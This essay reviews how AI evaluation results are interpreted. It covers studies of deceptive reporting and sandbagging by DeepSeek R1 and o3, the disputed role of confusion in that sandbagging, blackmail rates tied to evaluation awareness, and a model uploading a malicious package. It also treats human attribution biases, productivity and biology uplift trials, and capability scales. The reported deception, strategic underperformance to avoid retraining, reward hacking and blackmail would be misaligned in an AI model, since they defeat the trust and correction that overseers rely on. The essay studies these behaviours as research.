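Other cases had different kinds of causes. DeepSeek R1 had to report on an evaluation that someone had tampered with. It gave a deceptive report in 46.9% of runs when the culprit was supposedly an earlier copy of itself, and in 7.4% when it was a developer acting as a whistleblower. R1's reasoning often appealed to consistency with the earlier copy, and Singh and colleagues attribute the deception to this desire for consistency. But when they removed the sentences about identity from the reasoning, the rate fell only to 33%, so consistency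 may not be the whole explanation. The paper also reports that *reward hacking*, or cheating for a high score, is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

### Was o3 confused?

The sharpest dispute about the method concerns *sandbagging*, deliberately scoring lower than one could. In one test that includes arithmetic, the model finds a policy in the documentation that developers will not deploy any model that scores above 50% on arithmetic and will retrain it to remove its knowledge of the subject. Both R1 and o3 sometimes answered wrongly on purpose, but this alone does not show that they wanted to be deployed or to keep what they knew.

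R1's reasoning suggested a more ordinary explanation, since it often treated the policy as a hint that the user wanted a low score. Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one version, the files included a note that the policy still applied but that the developers had meant to remove it from documents that models can see. The model therefore knew the consequences but had no reason to take them for a request. In the other version, the researchers deleted a confusing line about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the policy as meant for developers. R1 stopped sandbagging in both versions, and so did o3 when they applied the same changes to it. They wrote that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models.

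Bronson Schoen, who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), disagreed about o3. That paper had varied the consequence of a high score. If o3 had mistaken the policy for a request, it should have sandbagged regardless of the consequence, but it did so only when the consequence concerned its deployment or its capabilities. Singh and colleagues replied that the user's prompt began by mentioning deployment, so only those consequences clashed with it and caused confusion. Schoen then produced results from versions of the prompt without that opening, with 200 runs for each. In many of them, o3 still sandbagged at a statistically significant rate when it stood to lose its knowledge or its deployment, but not for the control consequences.

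Singh and colleagues accepted that this answered their objection, and they withdrew the sentence about full explanation. They now describe o3's behaviour in their own environment as consistent with confusion, though far from conclusively so. Schoen claimed only that confusion doesn't explain all of o3's sandbagging. His evidence for this is good, because he varied something for which the two explanations predict different results, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour the consequences account for.

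Schoen also objected more generally that some change to a prompt will almost always make a bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little about the cause. Singh and colleagues answered that they had designed their changes to remove only confusion, developed them on R1, and tried them on o3 without adjustment, rather than searching for a change that worked. This makes a lucky result less likely, but the changes might still have had other effects. A note about a deleted policy, for example, might also make the threat seem less immediate. Their conclusion about R1 holds up better than the one about o3, which they reached largely by applying their explanation of R1's behaviour to o3.

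### Asking the model for its reasons

A model's own explanation of why it acted can be unreliable, though asking for one would be much simpler. In the funding-email case, Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once, and the one with the largest measured effect wasn't the one it mentioned most. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers depended on how the researchers asked. In one environment, it could cheat by reading a file that contained a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked as a continuation of its own run, but never when shown the same record as an outside observer.

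In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have special knowledge of what causes their own behaviour. They collected conversations in which a model did something unexpected, then edited the prompts and reran them to find out which details had made the difference. They trained one small model to predict how such edits would change its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same data about the first. If the first had special knowledge of itself, it should have predicted better, but the two did equally well. The result was the same when the two models swapped roles. The study tried only this pair, larger models may differ, and earlier studies had disagreed. For now, a model's explanation of its own behaviour deserves about as much trust as a well-informed outsider's guess.

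Tools that read a network's internal activity didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues found that three of these tools didn't help another model predict which edits would change the behaviour any better than it could from the transcript alone. They suggest that the activity may not contain the causal link, or that current tools fail to extract it.

### When a model recognises a test

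Changing a prompt can also change whether the model thinks the situation is real. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or behaviour, that it is being tested. It is a condition of the test, like the wording or the tools, but the evaluator doesn't set it directly and may not know whether it is present.

Whether a model says it is being tested can come with large differences in behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Quoting the average of all the runs as the model's blackmail rate mixes these two conditions. But the comparison doesn't establish that the model's belief caused the difference, because nobody assigned the beliefs. Whatever led the model to call a run a test may also have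 made it more careful.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Lindner and colleagues describe Gemini models that recognised which bad action a test was looking for and deliberately took it, apparently because they saw this as their role in the exercise.

In the funding-email case, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in about 7% of runs and behaved almost identically in the others. Singh and colleagues call this *simulation awareness*, meaning that the model notices an artificial setting but doesn't adjust its behaviour to influence the result. A reader of their post suggested instead that Kimi always recognises the test and only sometimes mentions it. Under either interpretation, Kimi would behave the same way whether or not it mentioned a test. The researchers pointed out that in a UK AI Security Institute study, Kimi mentioned testing in about 25% of runs of a blackmail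 scenario, again with little difference in behaviour. They wondered why a model that always knew would mention it so much more often in the blackmail scenario, but agreed that the question is open.

Unspoken awareness is especially hard to study because no simple edit to a prompt removes it without changing anything else. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic looks for it with internal tools and describes the results in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, including those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic hedges most of its examples in these cards because it has no independent way to check what the tools find.

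A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic considers this misalignment and describes recklessness and a tendency to disregard such evidence. The stated belief may or may not have caused the upload. Even if it did, that is little reassurance, because a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real may think so when it is wrong.

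### Apes, signs and anecdotes

Scientists have had a similar argument about animals. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught chimpanzees signs from American Sign Language. Washoe, the most famous of them, learned more than a hundred, and reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Her admirers thought she had made a new compound word, but she could equally have been naming the water and the bird separately, and one occasion couldn't show which.

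The psychologist Herbert Terrace began his own project hoping to find that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim's teachers had often prompted his signs or made the same signs just before he did. Nim's longer sequences were mostly repetition. Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim had not learned to make sentences, and much of the field's funding soon disappeared.

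Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this episode with research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. They find the same three weaknesses in both: researchers attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. An anecdote about the agent that deleted the records supports only the claim that it did so once, but calling this "scheming" also attributes a goal to the agent. Summerfield and colleagues recommend more rigorous research, with proper controls and hypotheses, rather than abandoning the subject.

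The comparison suits a single alarming transcript, but it suits the best of the recent experiments less well. Researchers can rerun a language model from the same point a thousand times with one detail removed, at modest cost, whereas nobody could return Washoe to the moment before she saw the swan and take the bird away. The analogy is also awkward because the sceptics mainly discovered that Nim's behaviour depended on cues from people. Language models respond to cues too, but that alone doesn't make a behaviour harmless. A model that interferes with a shutdown whenever its instructions are ambiguous will do so in real offices, where ambiguous instructions are common.

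### The cost of always assuming confusion

Rushing argues that routinely discounting behavioural evidence is also an error. Anyone who explains every bad act as confusion makes the second error, because they have adopted a conclusion about causes without testing it. This form of the error is more comfortable and can look like scientific caution.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model disobeyed to pursue its own goal and a 95% chance that it was confused. She clarifies the instructions. A confused model would then stop 95% of the time, while a model with its own goal would stop 40% of the time, because clear instructions also influence it. If the behaviour stops, the chance that the model had its own goal falls from 5% to about 2%. If it persists, the chance rises to about 39%. If she discounts the behaviour whatever the result, she stays at 5% in both cases and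 misses that persistence is a reason for alarm.

She might defend the policy by pointing to its record. Singh and colleagues list ten concerning behaviours that turned out, on closer study, to have a more benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to deceive a user about search results, but it had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. This record is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but a weaker reason to trust the method that produced it, because a method that explained away every concerning behaviour would have the same record. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* made this point, noting that all of the post's investigations ended in something less alarming than the behaviour had first suggested.

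To test whether the method can detect a bad motive, researchers need cases where they know one is present. The group proposes building pairs of models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and one by mistake, and checking whether investigators can tell which is which. This would test for both missed cases and false accusations. Even a good result might not carry over to real incidents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that tools for examining a model's internals had done well at exposing habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, since narrow training tends to leave obvious traces. The same kinds of tools failed on behaviour that arose without such training.

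## How misread results lead to wrong predictions

Anyone who explains a model's behaviour wrongly will probably predict it wrongly. Suppose the agent that deleted the customer records had misread an instruction. A manager who thinks it was pursuing its own goal will watch the next agent for sabotage and leave the confusing instruction in place. Similarly, someone who treats a test score as a fixed property of the model will expect the same performance on work the test didn't cover.

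### Correspondence bias

People make a similar mistake when they judge one another. *Correspondence bias* is the tendency to explain what someone does by their character and give too little weight to their situation. The psychologist Lee Ross named it the fundamental attribution error in 1977.

Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error* describes a 1967 experiment in which Jones and Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. Some readers believed the writers had chosen their side, and others believed it had been assigned, for example by a coin toss. A side assigned by coin toss is no evidence of the writer's opinion, but even readers who knew about the toss thought the pro-Castro writers liked Castro more than the anti-Castro writers did.

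In 1977 Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz randomly assigned people to be questioners or contestants in a quiz. Each questioner wrote ten hard questions from their own knowledge, so they knew answers that the contestants didn't. Contestants and observers could see how the game favoured the questioners, but still rated them as far more knowledgeable. The questioners did not rate themselves as far more knowledgeable than the contestants.

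GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, but only Astra's harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning. A reader who credits the whole gap to Astra itself makes the same mistake as the quiz contestants, though a more understandable one, because the headlines didn't mention the harness.

Psychologists disagree about whether this tendency is an error. Krull found in 1993 that people asked to judge the situation drew conclusions about the situation from the same behaviour, so the bias depends partly on what people are trying to find out. It also varies between cultures. Miller reported in 1984 that American adults explained behaviour by character more than Indian adults did, while young children in the two countries hardly differed. Character is also sometimes the right explanation, as it probably is when someone is rude to every waiter in every restaurant.

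Distraction makes the bias worse. In a 1988 experiment by Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, people doing a second task at the same time made more extreme judgements of character. The researchers proposed that people infer character automatically and correct for the situation only if they have attention to spare. If people judge AI the same way, someone skimming the news about a chatbot's threat should be more likely to call the chatbot malicious than someone who has time to read how the test worked.

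There is some evidence that people show correspondence bias towards machines. In a 2022 experiment by Edwards and Edwards, participants thought a social robot believed what it said even when it had clearly been made to say it, and the bias was stronger for the robot than for a person. But judging a robot's opinions is different from interpreting a benchmark score, so correspondence bias is still only a hypothesis for why people read test results as traits. Researchers could test it by showing readers an alarming transcript, with or without the prompt that provoked it, and asking how often the model would do the same in ordinary use. If seeing the prompt made no difference to their predictions, the readers would be neglecting the situation.

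### What people expect after seeing one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured more directly how people generalise from a model's answers. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

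For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect anyone's opinion of a model's arithmetic. Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. These habits are sensible for judging people but can fail for models. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football team, then gave a wrong answer to an almost identical question about another player.

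Because of such failures, a better model can give its user worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The user of the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. The user of the second assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, so a third of its answers are wrong.

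Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight of them with people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 matched those expectations best for a user who accepts any answer that is more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who needs to be 99% sure. They concluded that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them when mistakes have serious consequences.

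The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the 99% level, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, a small difference for a sample of 500 question pairs. At that level the measure also depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score. The scores imply that this confidence averaged slightly over 60% for both models. People would therefore have been about as poor at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes as Alpaca's, which is a problem, but a smaller one than the conclusion suggests.

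Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make these misjudgements because they assume that problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI. They call this *human projection*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a test of 414 school mathematics problems, and it got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It did about equally well on problems people found easy and problems they found hard. But when participants predicted its results, their confidence fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

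Projection can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly good. Some mistakes were easier to understand than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a person might mistakenly explain where to install it, but would be unlikely to give advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger but equally useless answers.

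A more recent experiment found less sign of projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to earn 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. Mistakes on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about one cent more than mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. However, they did lower people's general expectations of AI significantly more.

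The study was designed to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Unlike the earlier work, it also showed people ten attempts with a simple pattern of mistakes. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept unusual mistakes if they can learn when to expect them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports that people who had been taught a model's patterns of failure could better predict whether it would succeed, although the teaching had not made their own AI-assisted answers on the same task more accurate.

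Researchers are susceptible to projection too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's in one experiment, researchers may expect the resemblance to carry over to related tasks, as it would between two groups of people.

### Mistakes on easy questions

If models made no mistakes on questions that people find easy, users would only need to check answers to the hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a safe range in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and tasks such as reformatting a timetable. They rated each question's difficulty by the share of people expected to fail it, and sorted the models' replies into correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers.

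Models did worse as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty predicted model performance better here than in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics test. But it was unreliable for easy questions, where users most want to trust it. With few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on the easier science questions, even the best models still made mistakes on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

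Suppose a model gets 3% of easy questions wrong and 40% of hard ones. An office gives it 1,000 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a clerk carefully checks every hard answer. She catches 40 mistakes but misses 30 others because she trusts the model on easy questions.

Checking everything might not have helped her enough. Older models often gave no usable answer, which warned the user, while newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark the models' answers, people often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could tell were hard. They did better on easy additions and many anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

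These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples don't show how common the problems are.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives better evidence, because the researchers removed faulty questions from benchmarks of simple tasks and checked every remaining mistake by hand. On one benchmark, the average number of mistakes per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9, so most of the apparent mistakes came from faulty questions. But almost every model still made some mistakes on almost every benchmark. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble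 counting the objects in a picture.

### The developers who thought they were faster

Institutions make the same kinds of predictions when they decide which tools to buy or which risks to guard against. In early 2025, many software companies expected AI tools to make their programmers faster, partly because models were improving quickly on coding benchmarks. METR tested this with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, expecting most to take no more than an hour or two, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

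Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that the developers thought AI had made them faster.

The benchmarks may have been less misleading than they seem. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents in early 2025 could reliably complete only some programming tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. That result was no reason to expect AI to do most of an hour-long job. It was no reason to expect a slowdown either, because developers can ignore a tool that doesn't help. The benchmarks tested agents working alone, whereas METR tested people who had to decide when to use AI, write instructions for it and check its work.

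METR randomised only whether the developers could use AI, so the trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from the people, the tools or the tasks. The developers may have overestimated the tools and used them too often. The tools may have produced code that took a long time to fix. The tasks may have depended on knowledge of the project that the developers had and the AI lacked. The 19% slowdown is the combined effect for these developers on their own projects. Applying it to beginners or to new projects would repeat the first error, this time with a pessimistic result.

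METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. For developers returning from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect.

Even these estimates are doubtful, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted it for. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 50 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and doesn't affect the other 50. It saves her 25% of her time. If she withholds 40 of the tasks it helps with, the experiment will include only 10 of those and the 50 others, and the measured saving will be about 8%.

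METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) therefore calls the new data an unreliable signal. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Although some of the same people took part in both trials, the change doesn't establish that better tools solved the problem, because those people had also had more practice and no longer submitted the same range of tasks.

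Asking developers how much time AI saves them won't settle the matter. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. At that speed, an hour's work takes 20 minutes, whereas even the most favourable end of the interval for returning developers implies 37 minutes. The survey covered different people, and the experiment may have missed the tasks with the largest gains, so the respondents could be right, but the first trial is a good reason to doubt them. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about that trial.

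People other than programmers also overestimate these savings. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used easy and difficult versions of twelve types of task, and reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on the easy ones, such as writing a short thank-you note.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Models had done well on written biology tests, and in February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a trial that tested whether such knowledge helps people in a real laboratory.

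The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished in either group that the comparison can't rule out a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from the models lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by about six. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For growing cells, the success rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they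 estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

A regulator who predicted from the test scores that the models would turn novices into competent virologists would have been wrong. It would also be a mistake to treat the trial as proof that the models gave no help, because a modest benefit fits the data better than none.

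The completion rates don't show why the benefit was small. The models may have given bad advice, or the novices may have asked the wrong questions or been unable to tell good advice from bad. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which people can't acquire just by reading instructions. Researchers could learn more from the conversations. If the models mostly gave correct advice that the novices failed to carry out, better models alone might not help much. If the advice was often wrong, the next generation of models could change the result.

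### Limits declared too early

A weak result can mislead forecasters as badly as a strong one if they assume that its cause will last. Zhou and colleagues recall that early language models couldn't reliably add 20 and 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. A few generations later, models could add numbers of 50 digits or more. The early failures were real but poor evidence of what later models could do.

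In other cases, the limit may never have existed. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) reported in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* that three models did little better than chance on some judgements about language, changed their answers, and tended to say yes. Results like these encouraged the view that language models lack something basic that people have. A separate study found that people understood short puzzle statements better than models did.

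*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* repeated the puzzle test under different conditions. People did well when they could look back at the statements while answering. When the question appeared immediately after the statements, which discouraged rereading, their accuracy fell below that of several models. OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly.

Llama-2-70b, a model from 2023, matched the newer models' perfect scores when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of asking it to write a reply. The newer models' scores therefore don't necessarily mean that progress had removed the limit. At least for Llama-2-70b, the apparent lack of understanding seems to have been partly an effect of how the question was asked, as in Hu and Frank's tests of small models. Someone who had predicted that later models would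 need a new design to understand such sentences would have misidentified the problem.

The developer trial can be misread in the same way. Its 19% slowdown was widely reported, but a company that still relied on it in 2026 to decide against AI tools would have been using evidence about tools from early 2025. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over roughly the next year, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete went from under ten minutes long to about half an hour. The biology trial will become outdated in the same way, and relying on it for too long could do more harm, because underestimating a model there means leaving out a safeguard it needs.

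Failed predictions about what AI could never do don't show that every limit will soon disappear. People remember those predictions and may forget the weaknesses that lasted. To predict whether models will still miscount the objects in a picture in two years, a forecaster needs to know whether the cause is too little training on images, too little computing power or something about how the networks process pictures. She can't determine the cause by collecting more failed counts of the same kind.

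## Measuring how behaviour changes with conditions

To find out why models miscount objects, the forecaster could add objects to the pictures one at a time, make them overlap or shrink them, and record how the error rate changes. Some researchers want evaluators to do this routinely and report a *response curve* instead of a single score. The curve gives the probability of a behaviour at each level of some condition.

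### From two results to a curve

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model solves mathematics problems that take several steps. She first specifies the system, including the model version, prompt, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts. Then she hypothesises that problems with more steps are harder. She has to measure the number of steps without looking at the model's answers, so she counts them in a worked solution before the test begins. She varies the number of steps while keeping the topic, the wording and the size of the numbers as similar as she can, then fits a curve to the results.

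A common choice is the logistic curve, which has the same S-shape as the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(s − m)))

Here s is the number of steps, m is the number at which the model succeeds half the time, and a controls how steeply success falls around that point. Suppose the model solves 88% of four-step problems and 12% of eight-step ones. The logarithm of its odds of success falls from about 2 to about −2 over four steps, so a is 1 and m is 6.

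On a test with equal numbers of four-step and eight-step problems, this model scores 50%. A buyer's work might be 60% four-step problems, 30% six-step and 10% eight-step. The curve gives a 50% success rate at six steps, so the buyer should expect a score of about 69% (0.6 × 88% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 12%). The evaluator couldn't have predicted this by reweighting the test results alone, because the test had no six-step problems.

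A logistic curve can pass through any two such points, so the fit doesn't yet support the hypothesis. To test it, the evaluator can give the model 100 six-step problems. If the curve is right, the model should solve roughly 40 to 60. If it solves 80, either the curve has a different shape or something other than the number of steps makes the problems hard.

She also needed more than the four-step result. A model that solved 88% of four-step problems would solve about 77% of eight-step problems if it made independent errors at a constant rate per step, but the logistic curve gives 12%.

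### Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales

Most real questions are hard in several ways at once. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore rate each question on 18 scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, about a year after the preprint of the same title.

Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more skill. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests. *Volume* depends on how long a competent person would need to answer, so ten easy sums marked as a single question rate higher on volume than one easy sum, but no higher on quantitative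 reasoning. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

The scales run from 0 to "5 or above". The paper's supplement explains the levels by how likely a group of people is to include at least one who gets the answer right. At level 3, for example, a group of 1,000 would have about a 95% chance. That means about 3 in 1,000 people could answer, compared with about a quarter at level 1.

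For each scale, the researchers wrote a rubric that describes each level and gives three examples of it. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

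Five people rated a sample of the questions to check whether the levels made sense to others. Agreement among their ratings averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally considered good. They then settled on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86.

The ratings help explain why the same model can do well on one reasoning test and badly on another. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of a mathematics benchmark called OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning, whereas questions in the hard part of OlymMATH require about level 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge. Whether this model "can reason" depends on how difficult the reasoning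 is and what else the test requires, so the answer differs between benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They set two standards: the demand for the claimed capability had to average at least 2 and vary widely, and the demand for each unrelated capability had to average below 2. No benchmark met both. For example, a test of medical calculation mainly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in the information it received. The second standard is strict, because it is difficult to write a hard reasoning question that requires little reading comprehension.

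### Building a capability profile

A model may fail a question that needs level-3 logic because the question also needs level-5 chemistry. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues plot success against one demand at a time and use only questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit a logistic curve to the results and define the model's ability, roughly, as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They repeat this for every scale to get a profile of 18 abilities.

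The preprint illustrates how an ability differs from a score. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the relevant natural-science questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If the evaluator included every level-5 question 500 times, the score would fall below 40% because most of the test would be very hard. The ability would stay the same because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. The profile also comes from one model's results alone, so testing a much stronger model can't lower it, unlike model B's score in the earlier example of a centred Rasch scale.

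The profile therefore avoids two forms of the first error, but a different prompt, a calculator or more reasoning effort could still change many of the 18 numbers.

The numbers also differ in how much evidence supports them. Only about 300 questions make substantial demands on understanding other minds, and few questions on any scale go beyond level 5. To make sure every curve eventually falls, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half the weight in the fit. This assumption is reasonable, but ability estimates above 5 depend heavily on it.

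### Predictions on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The researchers tested whether the ratings could predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. For each model, they trained a *random forest*, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on each question's 19 ratings and whether the model answered it correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the questions, a random forest that used numerical representations of the words and a small Llama model fine-tuned for the same task.

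They measured accuracy by *AUROC*. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, this is the chance that the predictor rated the first as more likely to be right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The preprint reports these averages, which give more weight to the more accurate models:

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word representations |
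|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama, although training with them took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for Llama. They did better on unfamiliar material. Their probabilities were also more realistic, with predicted success rates on new benchmarks off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Llama.

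The average hides large differences between models. For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, predictions from the demand ratings scored 0.83 and those from the fine-tuned Llama 0.74. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the scores were about 0.71 and 0.70. The preprint suggests that the 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and include too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. Both explanations are plausible, but until someone adds such questions and the predictions improve, the evidence for the method is weakest for the kind of model that people now use most. o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so newer models would presumably leave even fewer failures to learn from.

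These predictions also don't use the ability profiles. The random forest learns directly which demands tend to accompany a model's failures. Its success is good evidence that the ratings contain useful information, but only indirect evidence that an ability score such as "4.3 in natural science" measures something real.

### Propensities need a band

Extra mathematical capability doesn't make a model worse at sums, but a model can be too cautious or too reckless to invest well. Suppose it has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The chance of choosing the best option therefore rises and then falls as caution increases, which a curve that only rises or only falls can't describe.

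Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe such a question by a band of suitable propensities with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They multiply a logistic curve that rises at the lower limit by one that falls at the upper limit:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here θ is the model's propensity, a is the steepness, which is increased for narrow bands, and A is a scaling factor that makes success certain in the middle of the band. For the choice between the three payments, the band runs from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk. With a starting steepness of 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, one at 0 does so 90% of the time, one at 1, the upper limit, 54% of the time, and one at 3, 4% of the time. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops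 out and the formula becomes an ordinary capability curve.

The experiments covered four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and *ultracrepidarianism* (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). The preference for red shows why the width of the band matters. If a red pot contains $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains $200 instead, a model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

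For each propensity, the researchers made about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that mistakes would reflect inclination rather than inability. GPT-4.1 set the limits of each band. The researchers then used system prompts to push twelve models towards one extreme or the other, in seven steps. In most cases, the measured propensity closely followed the prompt, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. Exceptions included GPT-4o on introversion, where the correlation was 0.60.

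Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, meaning it strongly favoured gambles. But its score changed with the prompt, so a company that deploys it with instructions to be careful shouldn't expect the same score.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities improve predictions. They used 360 questions about time, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that answers too readily would fail those. Predictors that used only Zhou and colleagues' 18 capability ratings had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69, depending on how the prompt pushed the models. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer too readily, raised the average by just under 0.02 in each case.

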